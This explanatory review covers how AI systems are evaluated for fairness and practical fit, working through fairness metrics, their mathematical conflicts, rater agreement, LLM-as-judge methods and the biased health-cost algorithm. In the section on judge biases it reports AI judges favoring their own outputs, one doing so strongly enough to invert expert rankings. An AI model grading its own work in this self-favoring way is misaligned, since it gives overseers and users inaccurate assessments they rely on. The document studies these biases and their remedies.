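# Human judgment, context and interpretability in evaluating AI systems for fairness and real-world fit

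## How AI systems are scored, judged and explained

Evaluating an AI system means collecting evidence about how it behaves and deciding whether that behavior is good enough for a particular use. These systems include decision tools, such as programs that rank job applicants or estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and large language models, which write text and increasingly carry out whole tasks as agents. Two questions recur for nearly all of them. The first is fairness, meaning whether the system treats groups of people, or similar individuals, alike. The second is real-world fit, meaning how far the intended users can use the output in the setting where they work or live.

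Early language software had narrow tasks, so developers could mostly evaluate it by comparing its output with a known right answer. Medical counseling, legal analysis and tutoring seldom have one right answer, and *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, argues that output of this kind needs human judgment. The review sorts evaluation methods into three tiers: automated metrics, language models acting as judges, and people. Explanations of how a model reached its output are a fourth source of evidence, but they don't show whether the output is good.

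### A résumé screener

Suppose a company gets 1,000 applications for similar jobs and buys a résumé screener. The program scores each résumé and passes every candidate above a cutoff to a recruiter, with a short written summary. The company wants to know whether the screener is fair and whether its recruiters can work with it.

An automated metric is a score that a fixed rule computes. For the pass-or-reject decisions, it could be the share of past applicants whom the screener classifies correctly, or the gap in selection rates between men and women. For the summaries, it could be BLEU or ROUGE, which both count how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. These scores take almost no effort to compute and come out the same every time, but they measure only what the rule covers. A summary that replaces the résumé's "managed a team of five" with "worked in a team of five"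 shares nearly every word with a good reference summary but would still mislead the recruiter.

A machine judge is a language model that grades another system's output. The company would give it a résumé, the screener's summary and some instructions, and ask for a verdict. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which developers write criteria in ordinary language for qualities such as correctness, completeness, clarity or tone, and the judge applies them to rank responses. A machine judge could grade all 1,000 summaries in an afternoon and would have a decent chance of catching the "managed" error, though it has biases of its own.

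A rater is anyone who scores or compares outputs, and what raters notice depends a good deal on who they are. An experienced recruiter might notice that the screener keeps rejecting people whose previous employer used an unusual job title. A rejected applicant might point out that the application form had no place for the relevant certificate. A crowdworker would probably notice neither, but could say whether a summary is readable. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* treats these as different acts of measurement and recommends choosing raters by what the judgment requires, with experts where a subtle error could be dangerous and end users where the question is satisfaction or practical helpfulness. All of these raters are slower and more expensive than a program, so the company will probably get human verdicts on dozens of cases rather than thousands.

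An explanation is the information that a method for studying a model gives a reviewer about how the model produced an output. For the résumé screener, this might be a list of the features that lowered one applicant's score, with a two-year employment gap at the top. The company can't get this from the other evidence. A person still has to decide whether an employment gap should count against someone.

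### Putting fairness into numbers

A fairness metric is a formula that compares how a system treats groups or similar individuals. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report more than fifty such metrics, many of them mutually incompatible, and call the choice among them a value judgment. Most of the debate concerns a handful of these metrics, and one worked example is enough to show how they conflict.

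Say 600 of the applicants belong to group A and 400 to group B, and 300 people in group A and 100 in group B are qualified for the job. The share of qualified people in a group is its base rate, here 50% for A and 25% for B. The screener picks 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified | 300 | 100 |
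| Qualified and picked | 240 | 80 |
| Unqualified and picked | 30 | 30 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 27.5% |
| Share of qualified people picked | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unqualified people picked | 10% | 10% |
| Share of picks who are qualified | 89% | 73% |

Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires the same selection rate in every group. The screener fails it, 45% to 27.5%.

The four-fifths rule is a looser version that four US agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the EEOC (2024) text, enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the most-selected group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Here the ratio is 27.5 / 45, or 0.61, well under 0.8. The threshold is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count as adverse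 impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. For example, if an employer picks five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another, the ratio is 0.6, but shifting one pick from the first group to the second would make it 1. Small numbers don't explain the screener's gap, because with 1,000 applicants, 17.5 percentage points is more than five standard errors. Even when a procedure has an adverse impact, the guidelines allow an employer to keep it by validating it, which means producing evidence that it relates to job performance.

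The rule's official standing is now uncertain. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of June 9, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they attach liability to unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions by race to avoid those effects. On this view, a gap in selection rates matters only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines themselves. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027. The same article stresses that the statute itself does not change. Private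 plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue over a practice with a disparate impact, so employers have a reason to keep computing the ratio even if the guidelines are rescinded.

Comparing selection rates ignores who is qualified. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections to statistical parity on these grounds, both from earlier work by Dwork and colleagues. The first is that a company can satisfy parity while treating one group carelessly. If the screener kept its record in group A but picked 45% of group B by lottery, selection rates would match, but a qualified applicant would have an 80% chance of selection in group A and a 45% chance in group B. The second is that parity can rule out a perfect decision. A screener that picked every qualified applicant and nobody else would select 50% of group A and 25% of group B, giving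 a ratio of 0.5, which is worse than the flawed screener's.

Hardt and colleagues instead propose two criteria that compare equally qualified people across groups. Equal opportunity requires that qualified people have the same chance of selection whatever their group, which means that true positive rates are equal. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for unqualified people, so that false positive rates are equal too. The screener meets both criteria, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in each group. A screener that made no errors would also meet both, which is much of the criteria's appeal.

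The recruiter sees only the candidates the screener has passed, and wants to know what share of them are qualified. That share is the positive predictive value, or precision, and predictive parity requires it to be equal across groups. It is 240 out of 270 (89%) in group A and 80 out of 110 (73%) in group B, even though the screener's error rates are the same in both groups. A recruiter who keeps track will learn that passed candidates from group B are less likely to be qualified, and may start to discount them.

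### Why the metrics cannot all hold

It would be natural to think that better engineering could fix this. It can't, except in special cases, and the reason is arithmetic.

Start with selection rates. If p is a group's base rate, then

selection rate = p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false positive rate).

The selection rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 for group A and 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275 for group B. If the two groups have the same error rates but different values of p, their selection rates can match only if the true and false positive rates are equal, which would make the screener no better than a lottery.

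Precision runs into a similar wall. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes the constraint as a single equation, where FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the share of qualified people whom the system misses, and PPV is precision:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

Hold precision equal across two groups with different base rates, and at least one of the error rates has to differ. (The exception is a system that never picks an unqualified person, for which precision is 100% and the false positive rate is zero everywhere.)

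The company can try to correct these disparities, but each correction has a drawback. To raise precision in group B to 89% while still picking 80 qualified people, the screener can pick only 10 unqualified people instead of 30. The false positive rate in group B then drops to 3.3%, compared with 10% in group A, and the selection ratio falls from 0.61 to 0.5. To equalize selection rates upward, the company must pick 180 people from group B, which has only 100 qualified applicants, so at least 80 picks will be unqualified and precision there cannot exceed 56%. To equalize downward, it must cut its picks from group A to 165, leaving at least 135 qualified people in that group unpicked.

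Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for systems that give probabilities rather than just yes or no. They set three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that in each group about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 turn out to be qualified. Qualified people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should unqualified people. All three conditions can hold together only if the system predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. A system that approximately meets all three must approximately be in one of those two situations. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a panel of human interviewers who give probabilities.

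A dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending, prompted both papers. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally predictive for both groups. Chouldechova reanalyzed data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County and found that both sides' figures were correct. The recorded rate of reoffending was 51% among the black defendants and 39% among the white ones, and with that difference, a tool with equal precision for both groups could not also have had equal error rates. The two sides disagreed about which kind of equality a court should care about.

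All of these measures depend on the label "qualified" being accurate. People assign that label, often based on old performance reviews or hiring decisions, and if those were biased, the base rates, error rates and precision are biased too. A screener could score perfectly on equalized odds when measured against labels that undervalued group B. Chouldechova also cautions that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and that a tool that satisfies a given formula can still have a disparate impact, depending on how and where people use it.

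### Asking people, and checking whether they agree

Human evaluation comes in a few standard forms, and the choice of form affects what the company can conclude.

In rating, a recruiter gives each of the screener's summaries a number, typically from 1 to 5, for a quality such as accuracy or helpfulness. This is quick and gives graded results, but the numbers only show order, so the step from 2 to 3 need not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. One recruiter's 3 may also be another's 4. A binary judgment (acceptable or not) avoids some of these problems but loses nuance.

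In pairwise comparison, a rater reads two summaries of the same résumé and picks the better one. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends this method particularly where raters struggle to use an absolute scale consistently. People often find it easier to choose between two things than to score each one. However, the result is only relative, so the preferred summary may still be useless.

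Rubric grading replaces the overall impression with a written list of criteria, each with points. For the summaries, a rubric might award two points if every date matches the résumé and two if the summary mentions any license the job requires, and deduct one for a claim the résumé does not support. Narrow questions like these often get more consistent answers than "how good is this?", but a rubric covers only what its author thought of. Machine judges can use any of these formats, so the same distinctions apply to them.

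Whatever the form, the company will want to know whether its raters agree with one another. The obvious measure is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict, but that number flatters them, because two people who accept most of what they see will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two recruiters each read the same 100 résumés and each accept 70. They both accept 60, both reject 20, and split on the other 20, so they agree on 80%. If each accepted 70% at random, independently of the other, they would both accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the résumés and both reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree on 58% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. A kappa of 1 would mean they always agreed, and 0 that they agreed no more often than chance, so their agreement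 is about halfway between the two.

The correction depends heavily on how lopsided the verdicts are, so kappa is hard to interpret without the acceptance rates. If each recruiter had accepted 50 of the 100, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. If each had accepted 90, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa would be slightly below zero, since the two would never have rejected the same person.

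Researchers often use kappa to decide whether one rater can stand in for several. Verheyden and colleagues tested whether human resources staff and job seekers understood a dashboard of fairness metrics. Two researchers independently graded a tenth of the open-ended answers against a rubric. Their weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.728. A common convention labels this "substantial," and one researcher then graded the rest alone. However, a high kappa doesn't establish that the raters are right. If two recruiters both favor long summaries, their scores will agree, but both will reward length.

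### Explaining the decision

Anyone can compute error rates, selection rates and precision from three columns of data: what the system decided, what the right answer was, and which group the person belonged to. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious because they use nothing about the résumé or the workings of the model. They prove that different mechanisms, which people might well judge differently, can produce exactly the same three columns. One screener might reject people for lacking a skill that the job requires, and another for living in the wrong neighborhood. If both rejected the same number of qualified people and the same number of unqualified people in each group, no oblivious test could distinguish them.

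The dashboard that Verheyden and colleagues built includes two metrics at the level of individuals. Consistency measures what fraction of the candidates most similar to a given person received the same recommendation. The other counts how often the recommendation changes when one sensitive attribute is flipped, for example from female to male. This resembles a paired audit, in which a tester submits two applications that are identical except for one detail, such as the name.

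Flip tests can miss bias, though, because deleting or flipping the field for sex does little if other parts of the résumé reveal it. A women's football club under "interests" will reveal it, and the name of a college might. Hardt and colleagues call these redundant encodings, and they are why simply hiding race or sex from a model does not make it fair.

Interpretability methods try to show more directly how a system reaches its decisions. Feature attribution assigns each input, such as years of experience or an employment gap, a number for how much it raised or lowered an applicant's score. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision, such as one more year of experience for a rejected applicant. Activation-based methods search the numbers that a neural network computes between input and output for patterns that correspond to a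 concept, such as the applicant's sex, and sometimes alter those numbers to see whether the decision changes.

Explanation methods need different amounts of access to a model. An outside auditor with black-box access, who can only submit résumés and see the results, can search for counterfactuals and estimate some attributions by trial and error. Activation-based methods need white-box access to the model's internals, which vendors may not be willing to give. A language model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which a recruiter would find far easier to read than a table of attributions. But the model generates that reasoning too, and it may leave out factors that influenced the decision.

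Researchers disagree about how much weight each kind of evidence should carry in evaluating AI systems. Some would automate as much as they can, because metrics and machine judges can cover every output and run again each time the system changes. Others would rely on people who know the setting, such as recruiters and applicants, because a system can score well and still be unusable or treat people in ways they have good reason to reject. Interpretability researchers would look inside the model, because a system can give acceptable answers for bad reasons, and those reasons may become apparent only later, on cases that nobody tested. Some would combine these sources. Szymanski and colleagues spent twelve weeks observing a team that did this while building a teaching chatbot. Experts helped write the criteria, a machine judge scored responses, and developers and experts added their own judgment.

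## The case for automated evaluation

The main argument for automating evaluation is that it can cover far more cases than people can. Suppose the company with the résumé screener wants to know whether the written summaries treat men and women alike. It runs a paired audit on 5,000 résumés, changing only the first name, and collects a summary of each version. Say the woman's summary is less favorable than the man's in 2% of pairs and more favorable in 1%. A recruiter who reads 100 pairs can expect to find about three differences, two favoring the man and one favoring the woman, which could easily be chance. Over all 5,000 pairs the split would be about 100 to 50, a gap of roughly four standard errors. But reading all 10,000 summaries at two minutes each would take one recruiter about eight weeks.

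A machine judge could do it in a day or so, for a few hundred dollars. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, collected about 17,800 judged conversations between chatbots and simulated users who wanted emotional support. This cost about $541, or three cents a conversation. At that price the company could rerun its audit after every update to the screener. The scores would also be fairly stable. When Huang and colleagues ran the same judge twice on the same conversations, the noise between runs was about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale.

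Experts might be better evaluators, but using them at scale is rarely feasible. For *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) needed thousands of comparisons between AI-generated research ideas and reports from people with advanced degrees and a working knowledge of the field, and concluded that they could not get them. Crowdworkers are the usual cheap substitute, but machine judges can be better. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares expert ratings of summaries with crowd ratings and with the scores of two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. On consistency, meaning whether a summary is faithful to its source, Gemma 3's chance-corrected agreement with the experts was 0.65, compared with −0.35 for the crowd. Both models also agreed with the experts more than the crowd did on coherence and relevance, but on fluency,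 the models and the crowd all agreed with the experts less than chance would predict.

### How a machine judge works

The method goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023), which proposed using strong language models to grade chatbots. The researchers compared the models' judgments with the preferences of 58 experts on MT-Bench, their set of test questions, and of thousands of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Strong models agreed with the human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. Most later model judges work in much the same way.

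The developer first writes a prompt with the task, the output to be graded, the criteria and the format of the verdict, such as a score from 1 to 10 for accuracy. Huang and colleagues also required one supporting quote with each score, which a human reviewer can check.

The judge then needs a standard. The easiest to apply is a reference answer, because the judge only has to decide whether two answers match. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a judge this way to mark data-analysis agents' answers, and human checkers in a blind audit agreed with it 93% of the time (kappa 0.86). Open-ended work has no reference answer, so developers supply a rubric and sometimes background material. *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had judges grade AI-generated research ideas against a rubric, and gave them a fixed set of related papers for most criteria. One of the judges in *JudgeBench*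 (2024) writes its own answer first and then compares both candidates with it.

The next step is to keep irrelevant information from affecting the verdict. Developers remove the names of the systems that produced the outputs. If the judge compares two outputs, they run it twice, reversing the order the second time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard rule that an output must win both times, or the result is a tie. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, avoid order effects by having the judge score each output in a separate prompt.

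Finally, a program combines the verdicts. For scores, this is usually a mean or a median over runs, criteria or judges. For comparisons, a common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength s such that

probability that A beats B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The program looks for the strengths that best fit all the recorded wins. A competitor with strength 2 should beat one with strength 1 two times out of three. Artiles and colleagues used this method to rank 38 AI-written research reports from 224 verdicts, without comparing every pair.

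### Do judges agree with experts?

The low cost of automated evaluation is useful only if the verdicts are good. Verdicts often can't be checked against a right answer, so researchers ask whether an automated judge agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. DeShong and colleagues propose this as the final test before anyone relies on a judge, although they have not yet run it on their own judge.

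Several studies from 2026 used human evaluators. Liu and colleagues had three experts score 72 research ideas on six qualities without knowing which system had produced each idea. Artiles and colleagues recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computing or AI, each of whom compared one pair of research reports. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used five experts to check its judges' labels for memorization and validity as well as a five-level score for structure. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu asked 16 practicing managers to rate AI-written business advice on four criteria.

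| Study | Items | Human raters | Measure | Judge with humans | Humans with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 72 ideas | 3 | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Artiles and colleagues | 10 pairs of reports | 50 (5 per pair) | Same verdict | 68% | 58% |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | 135 answers | 5 | Kappa | 0.77 to 0.84 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
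| Ozturk Birim and colleagues | 10 scenarios, 4 criteria each | 16 | Rank correlation | 0.715 | 0.158 |

The scientific-laws study is probably the most convincing of these because it has the most items, the experts agree well with one another, and each of the five experts agreed with the judge at a kappa between 0.66 and 0.88. On validity, however, the judge's 0.82 is only at the bottom of the human range.

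The 0.59 in *InsightPro* is for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. Its agreement with experts matched or exceeded the experts' agreement with each other on every quality except soundness, meaning whether an idea's core argument holds. Experts also agreed least on soundness. Agreement was higher for stronger judges, starting at 0.43 for the weakest of the five models tested. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a similar pattern. It tested 21 judges, partly on JudgeBench, which consists of hard answer pairs where one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reached a kappa of 0.31, GPT-5.4 reached 0.61, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88. If each answer in a pair is equally likely to be the right one, those figures correspond to about 65%, 80% and 94% correct. Decisions to reject machine judges based on 2024 results are therefore worth reconsidering.

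In the research-report study, experts choosing between two reports agreed with each other 58% of the time. Coin flips would agree 50% of the time, so matching the experts is a low bar. But the judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with the experts 68% of the time and could hardly have done much better. If every expert had a 70% chance of choosing the report most experts would prefer, two experts would agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, and a judge that always chose the preferred report would agree with each expert 70% of the time. GPT-5.5 also sided with the majority on 8 of the 10 pairs. However, with only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' own 58%. The judge could therefore be better than a typical expert or slightly worse.

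DeShong and colleagues propose a test that a judge passes if its agreement with experts is "not distinguishable" from the agreement among experts. Small samples are a general problem for this test because differences are harder to detect with fewer items, so a mediocre judge can pass because the study was small.

### Comparing a judge with an average

In the managerial study, the judge's correlation with the mean of all 16 managers was 0.715, more than four times the average correlation of 0.158 across all 120 pairs of individual managers. Ozturk Birim and colleagues infer that the judge tracks aggregate expert opinion more consistently than one expert tracks another. That is literally true, but a correlation with a group's mean and a correlation between two individuals measure different things.

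A manager's score depends partly on the quality of the advice and partly on the manager's taste, mood and attention. Averaging 16 scores cancels out most of the personal part. Almost anyone's scores, including the managers' own, would correlate better with that average than with a single manager's scores.

A fairer question is how well one manager would track the mean of the other fifteen. If every pair of raters has the same correlation r, and all raters spread their scores equally, then the correlation between one rater and the mean of k others is

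r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.158 and k = 15, this gives 0.61 / 1.79, or about 0.34. So the judge should be compared with 0.34 rather than 0.158, and about a third of its apparent lead disappears. It still leads comfortably. The same reasoning in reverse implies that the judge would correlate at about 0.33 with a typical individual manager, roughly twice as well as another manager would. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and only approximate for the rank correlations in this study.)

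How much to trust that lead depends on how many of the scores are independent. The study has 40 scores per rater, but they cover only ten scenarios. If all 40 were independent, a rough 95% interval for the judge's 0.715 would be 0.52 to 0.84, which excludes 0.34. If they were equivalent to only ten independent scores, the interval would be 0.15 to 0.93, wide enough to include 0.34. The effective number is presumably somewhere between ten and 40.

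Scores can also correlate highly and still differ widely in level. The judge's scores averaged 3.53 out of 5, compared with 4.58 for the managers, and the judge came within one point of the managers' mean only 57.5% of the time. A company could reasonably use this judge to choose the better of two pieces of advice, but not to decide whether managers would find the advice acceptable.

*InsightPro* raises the same question, because Liu and colleagues do not specify whether the 0.59 compares GPT-6 Astra with individual experts or with their average. The comparison with 0.57 is fair if they used individual experts. If they used the average of all three, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.50 with a typical expert, and the judge would be somewhat worse than a fourth expert rather than as good.

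Other researchers have noticed the problem. In *EuroExec* (2026), a study of executive decision tasks, a judge also correlated better with human evaluators than they did with one another. The paper calls it "wrong-headed" to conclude that the judge represents the average human better than a single evaluator does. It attributes the stronger correlation to the judge's more extreme scores, which were too high for the best models and too low for the worst. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) addresses the averaging problem directly. It reports both the agreement between humans and a matched human baseline for agreement with the pooled label, so that readers can compare the judge with humans on the same measure. Future agreement studies should also report this baseline, since it requires no extra data.

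### Known biases and what to do about them

A judge that agrees with experts on average can still make systematic errors. The best-documented errors occur when the judge is influenced by the order of the answers, their length and formatting, or whether it wrote them.

Some AI judges show position bias, meaning they favor whichever answer comes first or last. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the effect at up to 10 to 15 percentage points, but it varies greatly between models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), three judges compared summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its choice when the order was reversed in 908 cases, and in 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its choice in 142 cases, with only a mild lean toward the second summary. In *Reliability without Validity*, however, Haiku 4.5 was one of three Anthropic judges whose position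 bias averaged 0.02. The two studies used different tasks and measures, which suggests that a low bias score on someone else's benchmark is weak evidence of how a judge will behave on one's own task.

Running both orders shows when a verdict depends on the order of the answers, but it requires judging each pair twice. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that swapping improved verdicts on ordinary data, where many pairs are close to a tie. On LLMBar, a benchmark of deliberately tricky pairs in which one answer is clearly better, swapping lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 percentage points because it discarded correct verdicts. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) offers a possible way to avoid the second run. A simple classifier can use the judge's internal activations from the first run to predict whether the verdict would change in the second. It worked on all four judges tested, but it requires white-box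 access to the judge.

Scoring one output at a time doesn't remove order effects entirely. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), the order in which a rubric lists the possible scores or the criteria can shift the result. The remedy is to shuffle the list several times and average the results.

Early automated judges clearly favored long answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews studies in which GPT-4 preferred the longer of two comparable answers, and sometimes preferred a long answer that was wrong. The main remedy is a length-controlled win rate. An analyst fits a regression that predicts the judge's preferences partly from the difference in length, then removes the length term to estimate which model would win if both answers were equally long. This brought automated rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena's human users.

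Length bias may now be much smaller. All 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* had a length bias of 0.010 or less on MT-Bench, though this result covers only one rubric and one way of measuring length. Formatting looks like the bigger problem today. In *Judging the Judges*, human annotators preferred answers with markdown formatting (such as headings and bullet points) 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred them 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. Asking the Claude judge to reason before its verdict reduced its bias only from 0.68 to 0.49. It would be simpler for the résumé company to strip the formatting from every summary before the judge reads it.

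Many AI judges favor their own output, and a preference for familiar text seems to explain only part of this. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a passage more easily. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how judges treat their own and other models' outputs at similar levels of familiarity, using a ratio that is above 1 when a judge favors itself. Among the most familiar outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on a coding benchmark but only 1.03 on a medical one. On the coding tasks it reached 1.88 when the judge recognized the output as its own, so removing names from the outputs isn't enough. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also found only a modest link between familiarity and preference, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4. Its judge tended to favor English answers over Chinese ones even when both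 were equally familiar, which would matter to a company with bilingual applicants.

This bias can be serious. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), GPT-5.5 favored its own answers so strongly that its rankings correlated negatively with those of clinical experts. The bias can also go undetected in an agreement study. In the *InsightPro* comparison, GPT-6 Astra generated all 72 ideas it judged, so overrating them all equally would not have changed its correlation with the experts.

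The obvious remedy is to use a judge from a different model family, or several. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed panels of diverse models, and DeShong and colleagues cite a study in which several small judges from different families came closer to human ratings than a single large one. Results from Huang and colleagues help explain why. The noise between different judges was about 1.4 points on their ten-point scale, roughly fifteen times the noise between two runs of the same judge. Adding a different judge can therefore provide much more information than rerunning the same one, which adds very little. A single judge's score also depends heavily on which judge the developer picked.

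Fairness audits have an advantage here because the same screener writes both summaries in the company's paired test, so a judge's preference for long, well-formatted or familiar text should affect both about equally and mostly cancel out. A judge's gender bias would not cancel out. If the judge rates a summary lower because it has a woman's name on it, the result will look like bias in the screener, so the company should replace names and pronouns with neutral ones before judging. Even then, a judge may miss biased wording, such as the screener calling men "decisive" and women "supportive", and so may a whole panel of judges with similar training. To check for this, the company needs people to read a sample of the pairs, and it can also use their ratings to correct the machine ratings statistically.

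## The case for human judgment of context

Someone has to decide what to measure before an automated evaluation can start, and the case for human judgment is largely about that decision. An evaluator who doesn't know the setting can measure the wrong thing, however precise the measurement is. People who know a hospital, a court or a hiring process can say whether a system has the right goal, which differences between people should affect its output, and what will happen when someone acts on that output.

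### Predicting cost instead of need

Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used tool in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

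The data covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software computed a risk score for each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enroll them.

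The score actually predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year, and it did so about equally well for black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995.

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with the patients' health, using diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. At the 97th percentile, black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score. Spending explained the difference, because black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer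 patients may still struggle with transportation, work or child care, and black patients may trust doctors less or get different treatment from them.

The researchers simulated a fairer selection for the program by replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. In the simulation, the share of black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

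An accuracy check could not have revealed this. Suppose, for simplicity, that each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year for a white patient and $1,600 for a black patient. A perfect predictor of cost would give the same $8,000 score to a white patient with four conditions and a black patient with five. The check would find no error for either patient, and improving accuracy would not help. Error rates, precision and calibration also miss the problem when the evaluator computes them against cost.

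Selection rates don't depend on a label, but here they would have misled an auditor. Black patients were 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those the algorithm automatically identified, which made them about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to be selected. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule from employment law would have concluded that the algorithm disadvantaged white patients. That conclusion ignores that Black patients were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for white patients.

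To find the fault, the researchers had to know that the program existed to help sick patients rather than expensive ones, that black patients often receive less care for the same illness, and which hospital records would show illness directly. Health researchers had known about the spending gap for at least two decades, yet cost was still the standard target across the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it graded them on how well they predicted cost.

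*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists may not have realized how far unequal access would affect a cost-based target, compliance teams may not have known how to test for it, and clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect undertreatment. The paper also cautions that the study covered one algorithm at one medical center. However, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data from about 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the bias.

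The doctors who decided on enrollment corrected only a small part of the bias. They saw information from patients' records as well as the scores, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each score level, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health within each level. The doctors may have corrected so little because a pattern across thousands of patients is hard to see in one patient's file. This seriously qualifies the case for human judgment, since having a person review patients at the end of the process was a poor substitute for having someone question what the score was designed to predict.

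### Why choosing a fairness metric is a value judgment

Once people agree on the target, they still have to decide what counts as treating groups fairly. The impossibility results of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues prove that common fairness metrics usually conflict, but they don't determine which one to give up. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that this choice has to depend on the social setting.

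A résumé screener and a tool that predicts a defendant's risk can call for different fairness measures. If the screener passes an unqualified applicant, the employer wastes a little time on an interview, but rejecting a qualified applicant ends that person's application. This is a reason to care most about equal true positive rates across groups. In criminal justice, a false positive can keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended, so equal false positive rates may matter more.

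Someone could reasonably disagree with either conclusion. An employer with few interview slots might care more about precision, and a court might give more weight to the victims of people it wrongly releases. These disagreements are about which harms matter most and who should bear them, so more data on the model's errors would not necessarily resolve them.

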